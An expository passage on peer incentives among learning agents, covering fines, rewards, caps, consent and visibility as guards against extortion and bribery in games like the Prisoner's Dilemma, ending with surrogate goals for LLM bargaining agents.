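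If agents could also refuse fines, nobody could use fines to extort others. But defectors would refuse fines too, so enforcement would fail, as it does under MATE and DRIVE when a defector sends no request.

An agent can refuse extortion through moves by defecting, which lowers both payoffs. This works if the extorter is also learning and finds that a fairer split earns it more. The "unbending" strategies in *Outlearning extortioners* rely on this idea. An agent whose designer has fixed such a strategy can outlast an extorter that still adapts. If neither side changes its strategy, both stay at −2.

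### Caps and reward-only channels

A cap on incentives cannot prevent exploitation without also preventing cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any incentive above 1 is enough to exploit another agent or to bring about cooperation, so a cap below 1 prevents both. In the bribery example, a cap below 1 would stop the bribe, but it would also stop A from getting B to do harmless things that lower B's own payoff by the same amount.

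Caps are more useful against false signals, so a lying neighbour can do less damage under MATE than under DRIVE. The cap has to apply to the total an agent receives, because if nine agents could each fine a tenth agent 0.5, they could together take 4.5 from it.

If agents can only reward each other, none can push another below −2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma by threatening a fine. They can still offer bribes or extort each other through their moves. Agents who receive rewards can also still end up worse off, as the recipient did in the one-sided Escape Room. Groups lose the most efficient way to maintain cooperation, though they no longer face antisocial punishment.

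### Consent and visibility

Christoffersen and colleagues let their agents refuse a contract, but this right protects an agent only as well as the outcome without a contract does. An agent that expects −3 if it refuses, because it would face a defector that can fine it 1.1, would accept a contract that gives it −2.9.

Everyone the deal affects also has to consent. A and B would both agree to the bribe. If C also had to agree, no payments could make the act acceptable to all three, because it lowers their total by 3, so at least one of them would have to lose. A veto for every affected agent therefore blocks all deals that lower the total. It can also block deals that raise the total, if an agent that would lose little holds out for most of the gain.

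An agent can veto a deal only if it knows about it. If third parties can see who rewards whom and for what, they can also make counter-offers, warn others or stop cooperating with the briber. But this visibility also lets agents see who penalized them and take revenge.

Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest having a central unit manage the exchange of rewards, which would let one party check them. That unit would also be a single point of failure, which peer incentives avoid. They also propose that agents keep exploring independently of any incentives, so they can notice when they would do better to ignore a signal.

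Another approach limits the damage from threats without trying to prevent them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies agents that act on a person's behalf and have an extra goal the person does not care about, such as preventing a sum of money from being burned. The agent responds to threats against this goal as it would to threats against the person's real interests. A threatener then has no reason to target the real interests, and if it carries out its threat, the person loses nothing that matters to them. The threatener may still get what it demands, because the agent is as willing to give in as before.
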